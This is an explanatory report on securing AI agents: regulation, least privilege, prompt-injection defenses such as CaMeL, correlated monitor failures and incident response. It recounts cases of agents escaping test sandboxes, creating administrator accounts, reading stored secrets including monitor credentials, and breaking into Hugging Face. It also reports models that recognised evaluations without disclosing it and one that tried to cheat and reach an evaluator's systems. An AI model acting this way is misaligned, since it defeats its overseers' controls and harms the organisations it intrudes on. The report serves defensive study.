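California and New York law leave most of these decisions to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including severe cyberattacks as the law defines them. They must publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. A developer can weaken its framework, but must publish the change and the reason for it within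 30 days. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not count, although another provision covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

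The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists "cyber offence" among four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. Developers that sign the code agree to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, send their assessments to the EU's AI Office, and usually bring in independent evaluators. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding, and the European Commission can fine developers that breach them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

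### Developers as their own judges

Under all three sets of rules, the developer still chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It also stands to lose money if it judges a model too dangerous to sell.

Developers have changed commitments that became inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. It had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that it had defined the relevant capability thresholds. But it had not published the detailed warning signs the promise included. OpenAI started rewriting its own framework in August 2026, as Astra was approaching the highest level.

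Holden Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that rigorous standards could take decades to develop, so companies should adopt imperfect commitments early and revise them often to improve them as they learn. On this view, critics should look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed. This is a good argument for allowing changes, but it doesn't help outsiders tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a framework. California's requirement to publish the reasons for changes helps a little.

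The record of 2026 also shows that developers do not always rate their models as harmless. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, delayed parts of its development and shelved the next version. AISI later tested Astra's capabilities and largely supported the rating, but it could do so only because it had access to the model. Such access still depends largely on voluntary agreements, like those that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes.

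Outsiders find it much harder to check whether safeguards are sufficient or whether a delay is real. Anthropic's October share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, but Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. Tech Trenches accepts that something probably did move, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but says the dates are still Anthropic's own. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains more broadly that even the best practices Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate".

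Both companies now ask for common rules. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed auditors to test models before release, and a regulator to have the power to block the most dangerous ones. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, which would let them check the dates of a delay and the state of the safeguards. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared thresholds, so that cautious companies don't lose out to careless ones.

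OpenAI would base those thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be easier to compare across companies than a judgment about "hardened" targets, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model can break into a network. Two models with the same score could pose very different cyber risks if one had been trained heavily on finding software flaws, so regulators would still need tests like AISI's.

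## How can an agent's identity and authority be limited?

After a developer releases a model, the companies that build agents on it decide what those agents can access. A mediocre model with administrator access to every server can do far more damage than a very capable one that can only read a calendar. Most methods for limiting this access come from ordinary computer security, where companies have long had to restrict what employees and programs can do.

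Suppose an administrator asks an agent to install a security update on all 400 of a company's web servers overnight. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, warns about a similar agent that has permission to change files almost anywhere. In the scenario, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might later need. A well-designed system could stop this request at several points.

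### Which agent, and on whose behalf?

The servers need proof that a request comes from this agent and not an impostor. The company gives the agent its own cryptographic key and lists it in a register. The agent signs its requests with the key, and each server checks the signature against the register. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend refusing any agent or key that isn't registered, and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running.

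Verifying an agent's identity isn't enough, because a person with few permissions could ask the agent to do something that only the agent is permitted to do. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. One solution is a credential that names both the agent and the person it is working for. The server then allows an action only if both have permission to take it. In the agencies' scenario, the employee had no authority over the firewall logs, so the server would block the deletion even though the agent had agreed to it.

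If an agent logs in as the administrator, which would be simpler, nobody can tell from the records which of them did what. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want access systems to distinguish agents from people and to link each agent to the user it serves. They list existing standards that could help, such as OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with limited rights, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs a cryptographic identity. They also ask basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task. The answer affects how companies keep track of agents that exist for just a few minutes.

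### Credentials that expire

Once the system has identified the requester, it issues a credential for that particular job. The credential might let the agent install one named update on one server within the next 15 minutes. An ordinary administrator password might work on all 400 servers for 90 days, and a thief who copied it could use it on any of them until it expired. Most thieves would find the short-lived credential too late to do much with it.

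Short-lived credentials do less to contain a hijacked agent, because the system keeps issuing it valid credentials for its assigned job. The damage then depends on what that job allows the agent to do.

### Only the access the task needs

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. For the patching agent, the company might divide actions as follows:

| Allowed without asking | Allowed with a person's approval | Never allowed |
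|---|---|---|
| Read which software version a server runs | Make a database change that can't be undone | Edit or delete logs |
| Install an update from the company's approved store | Restart a server that other systems depend on | Create accounts or change permissions |
| Restore the previous version | Patch more than 20 servers in an hour | Turn off security software |

The ban on creating accounts would have been useful at OpenAI in July, when its models gave themselves administrator accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents should never be able to change their own privileges. They also recommend checking permission for every request. A system that checks only when an agent starts could keep accepting the agent's requests after the administrator has cancelled the job.

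Patching is an easy case because the company knows in advance which actions the agent will need. An agent diagnosing a slow website, however, might need to look almost anywhere. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege to such agents but don't yet offer an answer. One reasonable approach is to let the agent read widely but change nothing, then request permission for a specific repair.

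A company can also limit how long an agent works before someone checks on it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, calls for "least agency", according to Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*. This means giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for a safe, limited task. A company could give the patching agent access to all 400 servers but require it to stop for a check after each batch.

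### An isolated place to run, with approved tools

The agent runs in an isolated environment and can reach only the update store and the servers in the current batch. If an attacker hijacks it while it is working on a batch of 20, it cannot reach the other 380 servers. Anthropic's engineers argue that isolation has to cover both files and network connections, because limiting only one gives weak protection. The company should test the isolation before relying on it. In several of the 2026 break-ins, testers wrongly believed that their models had no internet access.

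Isolation doesn't stop an agent from misusing a connection it is allowed to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can send the wrong thing to the wrong person. The company therefore also needs rules about what the agent may send and to whom.

The agent can use only tools and versions that the company has approved. Before installing the update, the system checks the software maker's digital signature to confirm that nobody has altered the file. The signature doesn't show that the update works. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, came from CrowdStrike itself. Tool descriptions also need checking, because agents are more likely to choose a tool with a persuasive description. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a plain, standard format for these descriptions. A short approved list offers much more protection than an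 open directory of add-ons, like the one where researchers found malicious software for OpenClaw agents.

### Limits on speed and spending

A speed limit gives people time to notice a mistake. If the agent patches 20 servers an hour and the company's monitoring detects a bad update within half an hour, about 10 servers fail. Without a limit, all 400 could fail before anyone reacts. A spending cap stops an agent stuck in a loop from running up a large computing bill.

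At 20 servers an hour, however, the job takes 20 hours. Attackers using AI may not wait that long. A better plan is to patch 5 servers, wait half an hour, then continue with batches of 20, 75 and 300 if nothing has gone wrong. That could take about two hours, and an update that fails quickly would affect only the first five servers. The administrator would have to approve the faster pace, but could do so in advance.

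### Approval and records

The agent needs a person's approval before it does anything that can't be undone. A web server is easy to restore if the company has saved a copy, but an update that rewrites the customer database may be permanent. Before the agent makes such an update, the system pauses and shows the administrator the exact change and the servers it would affect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners stress that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

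A separate system records each action, the agent that took it, the person it was working for and the result. The agent can't edit this record. The agencies describe another scenario in which an attacker uses a trusted purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent normally does this kind of work, so the company is slow to notice. Recording what the agent read before it acted would help investigators see that an instruction came from a supplier's document and not from an employee.

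Logs that include an agent's written reasoning can be long and repetitive, which makes the important parts hard to find. They can also contain passwords or customer data, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the systems they describe.

### Why training can't eliminate prompt injection

The agent has to read the update's release notes in case they mention a problem. The notes could also contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to copy the customer database.

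Older software prevents a similar problem by letting programmers mark which part of a database query is a command and which part is data. The database never runs the data as a command. A language model, however, receives the administrator's request and the release notes as a single sequence of text. Training can make the model much more likely to follow the request and ignore instructions in the notes, but the software does not enforce this.

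*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that other common defenses have the same weakness. Some use a second model to remove suspicious instructions before the agent sees them. Others mark the untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. These defenses generally depend on a model recognizing an attack, which none of them can guarantee.

Models differ greatly in how well they resist malicious instructions. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defenses against such instructions, about half of the attacks in one set and a third of those in another succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash when it had no added protection. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. But a model that follows one malicious instruction in 1,000 would still have about a 39% chance of passing all 949 tests if they were independent. Peters-Gill and colleagues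 also warn that their benchmark may not include the strongest attacks, and that attackers who adapted their methods in a large test had some success against every leading model.

Training is still useful because it reduces the number of attacks that the other layers have to contain. But the company shouldn't give an agent permissions that are safe only if the model never makes a mistake.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

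In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a design called CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"). It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model to plan and another to read. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together.

In the patching example, the planning model sees only the administrator's request and a description of the available tools. Before anything opens the release notes, it writes a short program:

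1. Fetch the release notes.
2. Ask the reading model whether the notes mention a change to the database, and accept only "yes" or "no".
3. If the answer is no, install the approved update on the next batch of servers.
4. If the answer is yes, ask the administrator what to do.

The reading model has access to the release notes but not to any tools. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it. Before the program uses any tool, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's policies, which might forbid installing a file whose name came from the release notes or sending customer data outside the company.

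An instruction in the notes to copy the customer database now has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the reading model can't add one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such designs, finds that an injection can't add an action to a fixed plan but can still make an answer wrong. For example, the notes might mislead the reading model into answering "no" when the correct answer is "yes", and the agent would then install an update that damages the database. The program would still run exactly as written, because the planning model had allowed for both answers. Researchers call this branch steering.

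The labels can also miss leaks of private information. Suppose the company's public status page shows "delayed" whenever a server is running old software. Anyone who reads the page learns something about the server, although no private file has left the company. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels tracking only the data can miss such leaks, in which private data determines what the agent does next.

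Under a stricter standard, untrusted text would have no influence on what the agent does. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version of CaMeL doesn't meet this standard. An agent that met it couldn't postpone an update because of a warning in the release notes, so there would be little point in reading them.

### How well these designs work

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to several specialized ones. They ran the same 949 attacks against five models, with no company policies switched on, and measured how often the attacks succeeded:

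| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

CaMeL made the most difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash Lite's figure may be low because the model failed to carry out some of the malicious tasks, rather than because it is good at recognizing attacks. It completed only about 28% of its ordinary tasks even without CaMeL or any attack.

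When each agent ran CaMeL separately, every successful attack depended on a message between agents. One agent had correctly treated some text as untrusted but then included it in a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. Protecting each agent separately therefore doesn't protect the system. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the second agent's planning model never sees the untrusted data. It stopped every attack in this benchmark, but its guarantee covers only systems in which each agent takes instructions from only one parent agent.

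This security makes the agents less useful. On a set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. These drops will probably shrink further as models get better at planning.

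Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If a server reports an unexpected error, an ordinary agent can try something else, but a CaMeL agent can only follow a path already in its program. Another problem arose when one agent couldn't find the data another had requested and returned something similar. An agent that asked for servers in Ohio might get a list of servers in Iowa and patch those, because nobody had written a step to check.

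Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planning model has to prepare for every window or pop-up that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a version of CaMeL for these agents. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for CaMeL agents in an earlier benchmark with text-based tools, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. The system retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models, though it improved some smaller models. False information on the screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch of its plan, and the paper's cross-checks reduce that risk but don't eliminate it.

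CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026). For the patching agent, the delay and the rigid plan are probably acceptable, because the work is predictable and a hijacking could affect hundreds of servers. An agent that investigates unfamiliar faults would lose more from a fixed plan and might do better with an ordinary design and read-only access.

### Rules, advice and drafts

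Very little of this is required by law specifically for agents. Most of the guidance published since late 2025 is voluntary or unfinished.

| Guidance | Date | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list | December 2025 | Voluntary industry guidance | Ten categories of risk |
| Booth and colleagues | February 2026 | Draft for comment | Questions about identity and a list of possible standards |
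| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | May 2026 | Government advice | Detailed security measures |
| Report from the Singapore meeting | July 2026 | Voluntary scientific consensus | Ten principles and who should carry them out |
| NIST control overlays | Not final | Proposed | Security controls for single agents and groups of agents |
| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024 | Law, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet | Automatic logs and human oversight |

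According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP's list starts with attackers changing an agent's goals, followed by misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and compromised suppliers. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists corrupted memory, insecure messages between agents, and people trusting agents too much. A company could use the list to check for risks it missed in its design, but would need to look elsewhere for detailed instructions on addressing them.

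The six cyber agencies give many more of those instructions in advice that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on May 1. The advice covers nearly every layer in the patching example, but the agencies also tell organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that can change 400 production servers, even though slow patching is dangerous too. The agencies recommend introducing agents in phases, so the company might begin with test servers and expand if the agent proves reliable.

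The consensus report that followed an international meeting in Singapore in May is more open to this kind of expansion. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including AI developers, academics and officials. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles:

- least privilege
- traceable identity
- records that others can audit
- testing before deployment
- resistance to attack
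- stability when several agents interact
- checks while the agent is running
- the ability to interrupt it
- decisions that people can understand
- human oversight

The companion report recommends giving agents more autonomy as they demonstrate reliability. It also divides the work among the companies that build agents, the companies that use them and the cloud providers that host them. For the patching agent, the builder would provide the permission checks, the company using the agent would decide what it may do, and the cloud provider would supply the isolated environment. The report finds broad agreement on least privilege, but it finds that methods for managing groups of agents are much less mature.

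NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Comments on its identity paper closed on April 2, and the paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans to produce a voluntary practice guide with worked examples that companies could copy. It is also preparing control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes as complete sets of security controls adapted to a particular use. The proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents.

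The EU's AI Act has the clearest legal requirements, but they cover only systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must keep automatic logs, and people must be able to override or stop them. An agent that patches ordinary office servers would probably not count as high-risk, but one that controls safety equipment at a power station might.

### Approval fatigue

Asking for approval too often can make people less careful. If the patching agent needed approval for six steps on each server, the administrator would get 2,400 requests. At 20 seconds each, they would take more than 13 hours, and the administrator would probably stop reading them long before the end. Approving the four batches instead, at five minutes each, would take 20 minutes and leave time to look at the results of the previous batch.

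Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, told NIST that approval fatigue is a serious weakness. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Anthropic has found that experienced users let agents act without approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt them more often. This suggests that people replace routine approval with looser supervision as they gain experience. The finding doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments, which matters more when an action can't be undone.

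The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. People would then review fewer requests. Approval by several agents would be a weaker safeguard if they all used the same model and were likely to make the same mistake.

### Agents from other organizations

These controls are easier to apply when one company runs everything. Suppose the software maker's own agent contacts the patching agent at 3 a.m. and tells it to install an emergency update immediately. The message might be genuine, and waiting until morning might be dangerous. But the company running the patching agent didn't register the other agent, doesn't set its permissions and can't see its logs. Booth and colleagues' initial project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

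Some of the technology for identifying agents exists. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that websites can confirm where they came from, and the internet company Cloudflare checks such signatures for its customers. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, abilities and safety certificates. Signatures and a central platform would help a company identify a software maker's agent, but neither would show whether someone had hijacked it.

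Peters-Gill and colleagues propose that information shouldn't become more trusted just because one agent has passed it to another. That principle also works here, so the patching agent can treat the 3 a.m. message as a reason to check the company's approved update store and wake the administrator, but not as permission to install anything.

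## How reliable are several safeguards taken together?

Any of the safeguards around the patching agent could fail, so the company uses several, an approach security specialists call defense in depth. An attack does harm only if it gets past every layer, so several mediocre layers can be much more reliable than a single good one, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

Suppose the company has a filter that removes malicious instructions from the release notes, a permission check that blocks forbidden actions, and a monitor that stops suspicious behavior. Each misses 1 attack in 100. If the misses are independent, all three layers miss the same attack 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in a million. But if 5% of each layer's misses come from a single cause that disables all three at once, that cause alone lets through 5% of 1 in 100, or 1 attack in 2,000. The three layers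 together then miss about 500 times as many attacks, although each layer still misses only 1 in 100.

The difference matters even more when attackers can keep trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher one.

### A model from nuclear safety

When several safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A nuclear plant may have three emergency pumps when it needs only one, but the spares are no help if a technician has made the same mistake on all three. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guidance on modeling such failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study.

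The 1 in 2,000 figure comes from the beta factor model. If *Q* is the chance that one layer fails and β is the share of its failures that come from the common cause, the chance that all *n* layers fail is about

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)^*n*

With *Q* at 1 in 100, adding layers gives these results:

| Number of layers | All misses independent | 5% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
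| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |

With the shared cause of failure, a second layer still helps a lot, but a third helps only a little and a fourth hardly at all. A company with three layers would therefore gain more by looking for what they share than by adding a fourth. Halving the shared portion of failures would lower the failure rate to 1 in 4,000.

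The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in its handbook for risk analysts that the beta factor model can be useful when data is scarce. The model's weakness is that it assumes a common cause always disables every component. The NRC's models instead use separate shares for events that disable one, two or three components. If 95% of failure events disabled one layer, 3% disabled two and 2% disabled all three, all three would fail together about 1 time in 4,900, nearly always because of a single event that disabled all three.

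The NRC can estimate these shares because it has records of 341 common-cause failures from 1989 through 2021. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents, so the 5% is only an illustration. The three layers would miss about 1 attack in 10,000 if the share were 1%, and about 1 in 500 if it were 20%.

The nuclear records suggest that separation helps. In a preliminary review, only about 10% of the common-cause failures involved similar components in different reactor units. But equipment that looks different can still share a part. For example, the seals on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1998.

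Layers that share no parts can still fail together, because some attacks are harder for all of them to stop. Suppose 99% of attacks are routine and each layer misses 0.5% of those, while 1% are skilled and each layer misses half. Each layer then misses about 1 attack in 100 overall, but about 1 in 800 gets past all three. An attacker can also look for the attacks that every layer handles badly.

### What safeguards for agents have in common

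OpenAI's research systems had several shared weaknesses before the Hugging Face intrusion. One was that many workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, a service that supplied agents with software packages. According to OpenAI, agents used this credential to set up their first message board without exploiting any flaw, and later used it as a starting point for gaining administrator access. Separate credentials would have made it easier to tell the agents apart and to cut one off without disrupting the others.

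OpenAI relied on Artifactory to give agents software without giving them internet access, and expected agents on different tasks to have no contact with each other. Both barriers failed through Artifactory, which made it a common cause of failure.

Prevention and detection can share a weakness too. On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An attacker who used such credentials to disable the sensors could defeat both kinds of safeguard with one theft.

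A management decision can have the same effect. OpenAI ran the tests without the instructions, filters and automatic reviewers that it uses in its products, and its monitoring of models' written reasoning didn't cover the tests either, so a list of the company's safeguards would have greatly overstated how many protected the tests.

Monitors that run on the same AI model may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. It also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities improved.

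Monitors from different developers may still miss the same attacks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. Forecasting differs from detecting attacks, but if two monitors each missed 1 attack in 100 and their misses had a correlation of 0.75, both would miss about 1 attack in 130, so the second monitor would add little. Giving monitors different evidence may help more than adding monitors, since *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors reading the same source tended to fail together.

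Training methods can also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods for making models safe with seven conditions under which they might fail. Three inexpensive methods shared almost all their weaknesses: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses would cost so much that companies might not use them. The analysis, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, rests on argument rather than experiments. It still gives a reason to spend more on a method that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it fails somewhat more often.

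### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concluded that no single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. It removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had been running. Two separate systems now restrict the network access of high-risk workloads, one around the agent's isolated environment and one in the surrounding computer cluster. If an agent takes over the first, the second should still block it. OpenAI is also adding tripwires that raise an alert when an agent accesses something it has no reason to access.

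OpenAI now monitors written reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behavior. A fairer test would use incidents that played no part in tuning them. The new network controls also failed at least once, in September, when a research model got limited internet access.

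OpenAI is using its own models to look for flaws in its research systems and to check that the isolation holds. Similarity between the tester and the agent is less of a problem here than it is for monitors, because a similar tester will tend to find the same flaws the agent would. A model reviewing the agent's actions may accept the same bad argument that persuaded the agent.

The company is also changing how it trains models so that they stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. If this works, fewer agents will test the other safeguards. But all copies of a model share the same training, so a failure could affect hundreds of agents at once.

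### Why testing can't prove a very low failure rate

The company with the patching agent could try to measure the joint failure rate directly by attacking its own system many times. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If no failures occur, setting this chance equal to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular disaster in their own operations.

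Even if 3,000 runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million runs. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million runs without a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against AISI's test network had a median cost of $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and 3 million would cost about $500 million.

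Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A critical flight system may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 3 billion hours of testing would take about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish such rates. Combining several versions of a program doesn't solve the problem, because engineers can't assume that separately written versions fail independently.

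Testing each layer separately takes far fewer attacks than testing them all together. If a layer stops all of 300 test attacks, its miss rate is probably below 1 in 100, so 900 attacks would be enough to test three layers. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a million, but this assumes that the layers fail independently, which nobody has tested. The company would learn more by collecting attacks that got past the first layer and trying them on the other two. If the second layer misses far more than 1 in 100 of these, the two layers share a weakness.

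The 3/*n* rule also applies only to a failure the tester has defined in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the chance that an agent's next session will contain a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. The method works like a bet that this chance has fallen below a chosen level. The bettor's money grows after each session with nothing new and shrinks after each new kind of failure. For 95% confidence, testing stops when the money reaches 20 times the starting amount. Unlike with the 3/*n* rule, the developer can check the total after every session without invalidating the result.

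In trials using records of real coding sessions, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. About the same number of runs could show that the chance of one specified failure was below 0.1%. The limit for new kinds of failure is much weaker because the coding agents kept failing in new ways. When a language model judged most of the sessions, the method needed only 896 fully reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

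Li and colleagues also point out that their method ignores how much harm a failure does. If an event too rare to appear in any test could do unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected loss. For a company whose possible losses are limited, the practical response is to reduce the damage an undetected failure could do.

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Suppose a model recognized the test in 80% of 3,000 runs and always behaved perfectly when it did. Only the other 600 runs would be informative, and the developer wouldn't know which ones they were. The upper limit on the model's failure rate would be 0.5% instead of 0.1%. Mistaking real use for a test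 is also dangerous. In several of the 2026 break-ins, models treated real companies as part of a test.

### Alerts and the authority to stop

When prevention fails, the loss depends partly on how soon someone notices. AISI describes a cyber evaluation that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually attempted to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

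An alert is of little use if nobody acts on it. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, including the June 27 alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a monitor flags 99% of dangerous runs but staff stop only half of those, about half of all dangerous runs continue.

The response on July 19 was better but still slow. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and created an administrator account at 16:48, which OpenAI deleted about eight hours later.

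OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its reasoning monitors detect something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On July 19, meeting these deadlines would have meant a pause by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. But the responders would have needed to know what to pause, and they didn't link the alert to ExploitGym until later. OpenAI is building tools that can stop all runs of a given test or type of agent, which would help when the exact source is unclear.

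The 30-minute rule makes stopping the default. If the alert had counted as severe, the rule would have required on-call staff to pause the June test, because the alert was genuine.

Frequent false alarms could weaken this rule. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 runs is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 99% of dangerous runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Staff would see about 100 false alerts for every real one. Checking each for 30 minutes would take 50 hours, so staff would be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly. Alerting staff only when a second, independent monitor also flags the run would reduce the 100 false alerts to about one, but would miss about 2% of dangerous runs instead of 1%. This is worthwhile only if the monitors' false alarms are in fact independent.

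Someone also needs the authority to refuse a restart. OpenAI restarted its tests in July before the people in charge had understood the message board, and agents escaped again a day later. The company now plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. This makes sense for a test, where a mistaken shutdown wastes some computing time. If an agent is halfway through updating a hospital's database, an abrupt stop could itself cause harm, so the operator would need to plan a safe state for the agent to return to.

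### Containing the damage and recovering

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access two days after they entered its production systems. The agents averaged about 150 actions an hour over the five days on record, so responding even an hour sooner can make a difference.

Withdrawing credentials is one of the fastest ways to cut off an intruder, but replacing individual passwords doesn't help if the intruder can create new ones. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. A company therefore needs a way to replace the keys it uses to issue credentials, and should practice this before an emergency.

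Separate networks limit how far an intruder can go before anyone responds. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products, which suggests the separation between its research and customer systems held. Separation was much weaker inside the research environment, where agents took over a whole cluster.

Backups reduce the loss even when nobody understands how the attack happened. They need to be out of the attacker's reach, or the same attack can destroy them. Maersk's one surviving server was out of NotPetya's reach only by luck. In Lloyd's worm scenarios, deleting the victims' backups adds $34 billion to the damage.

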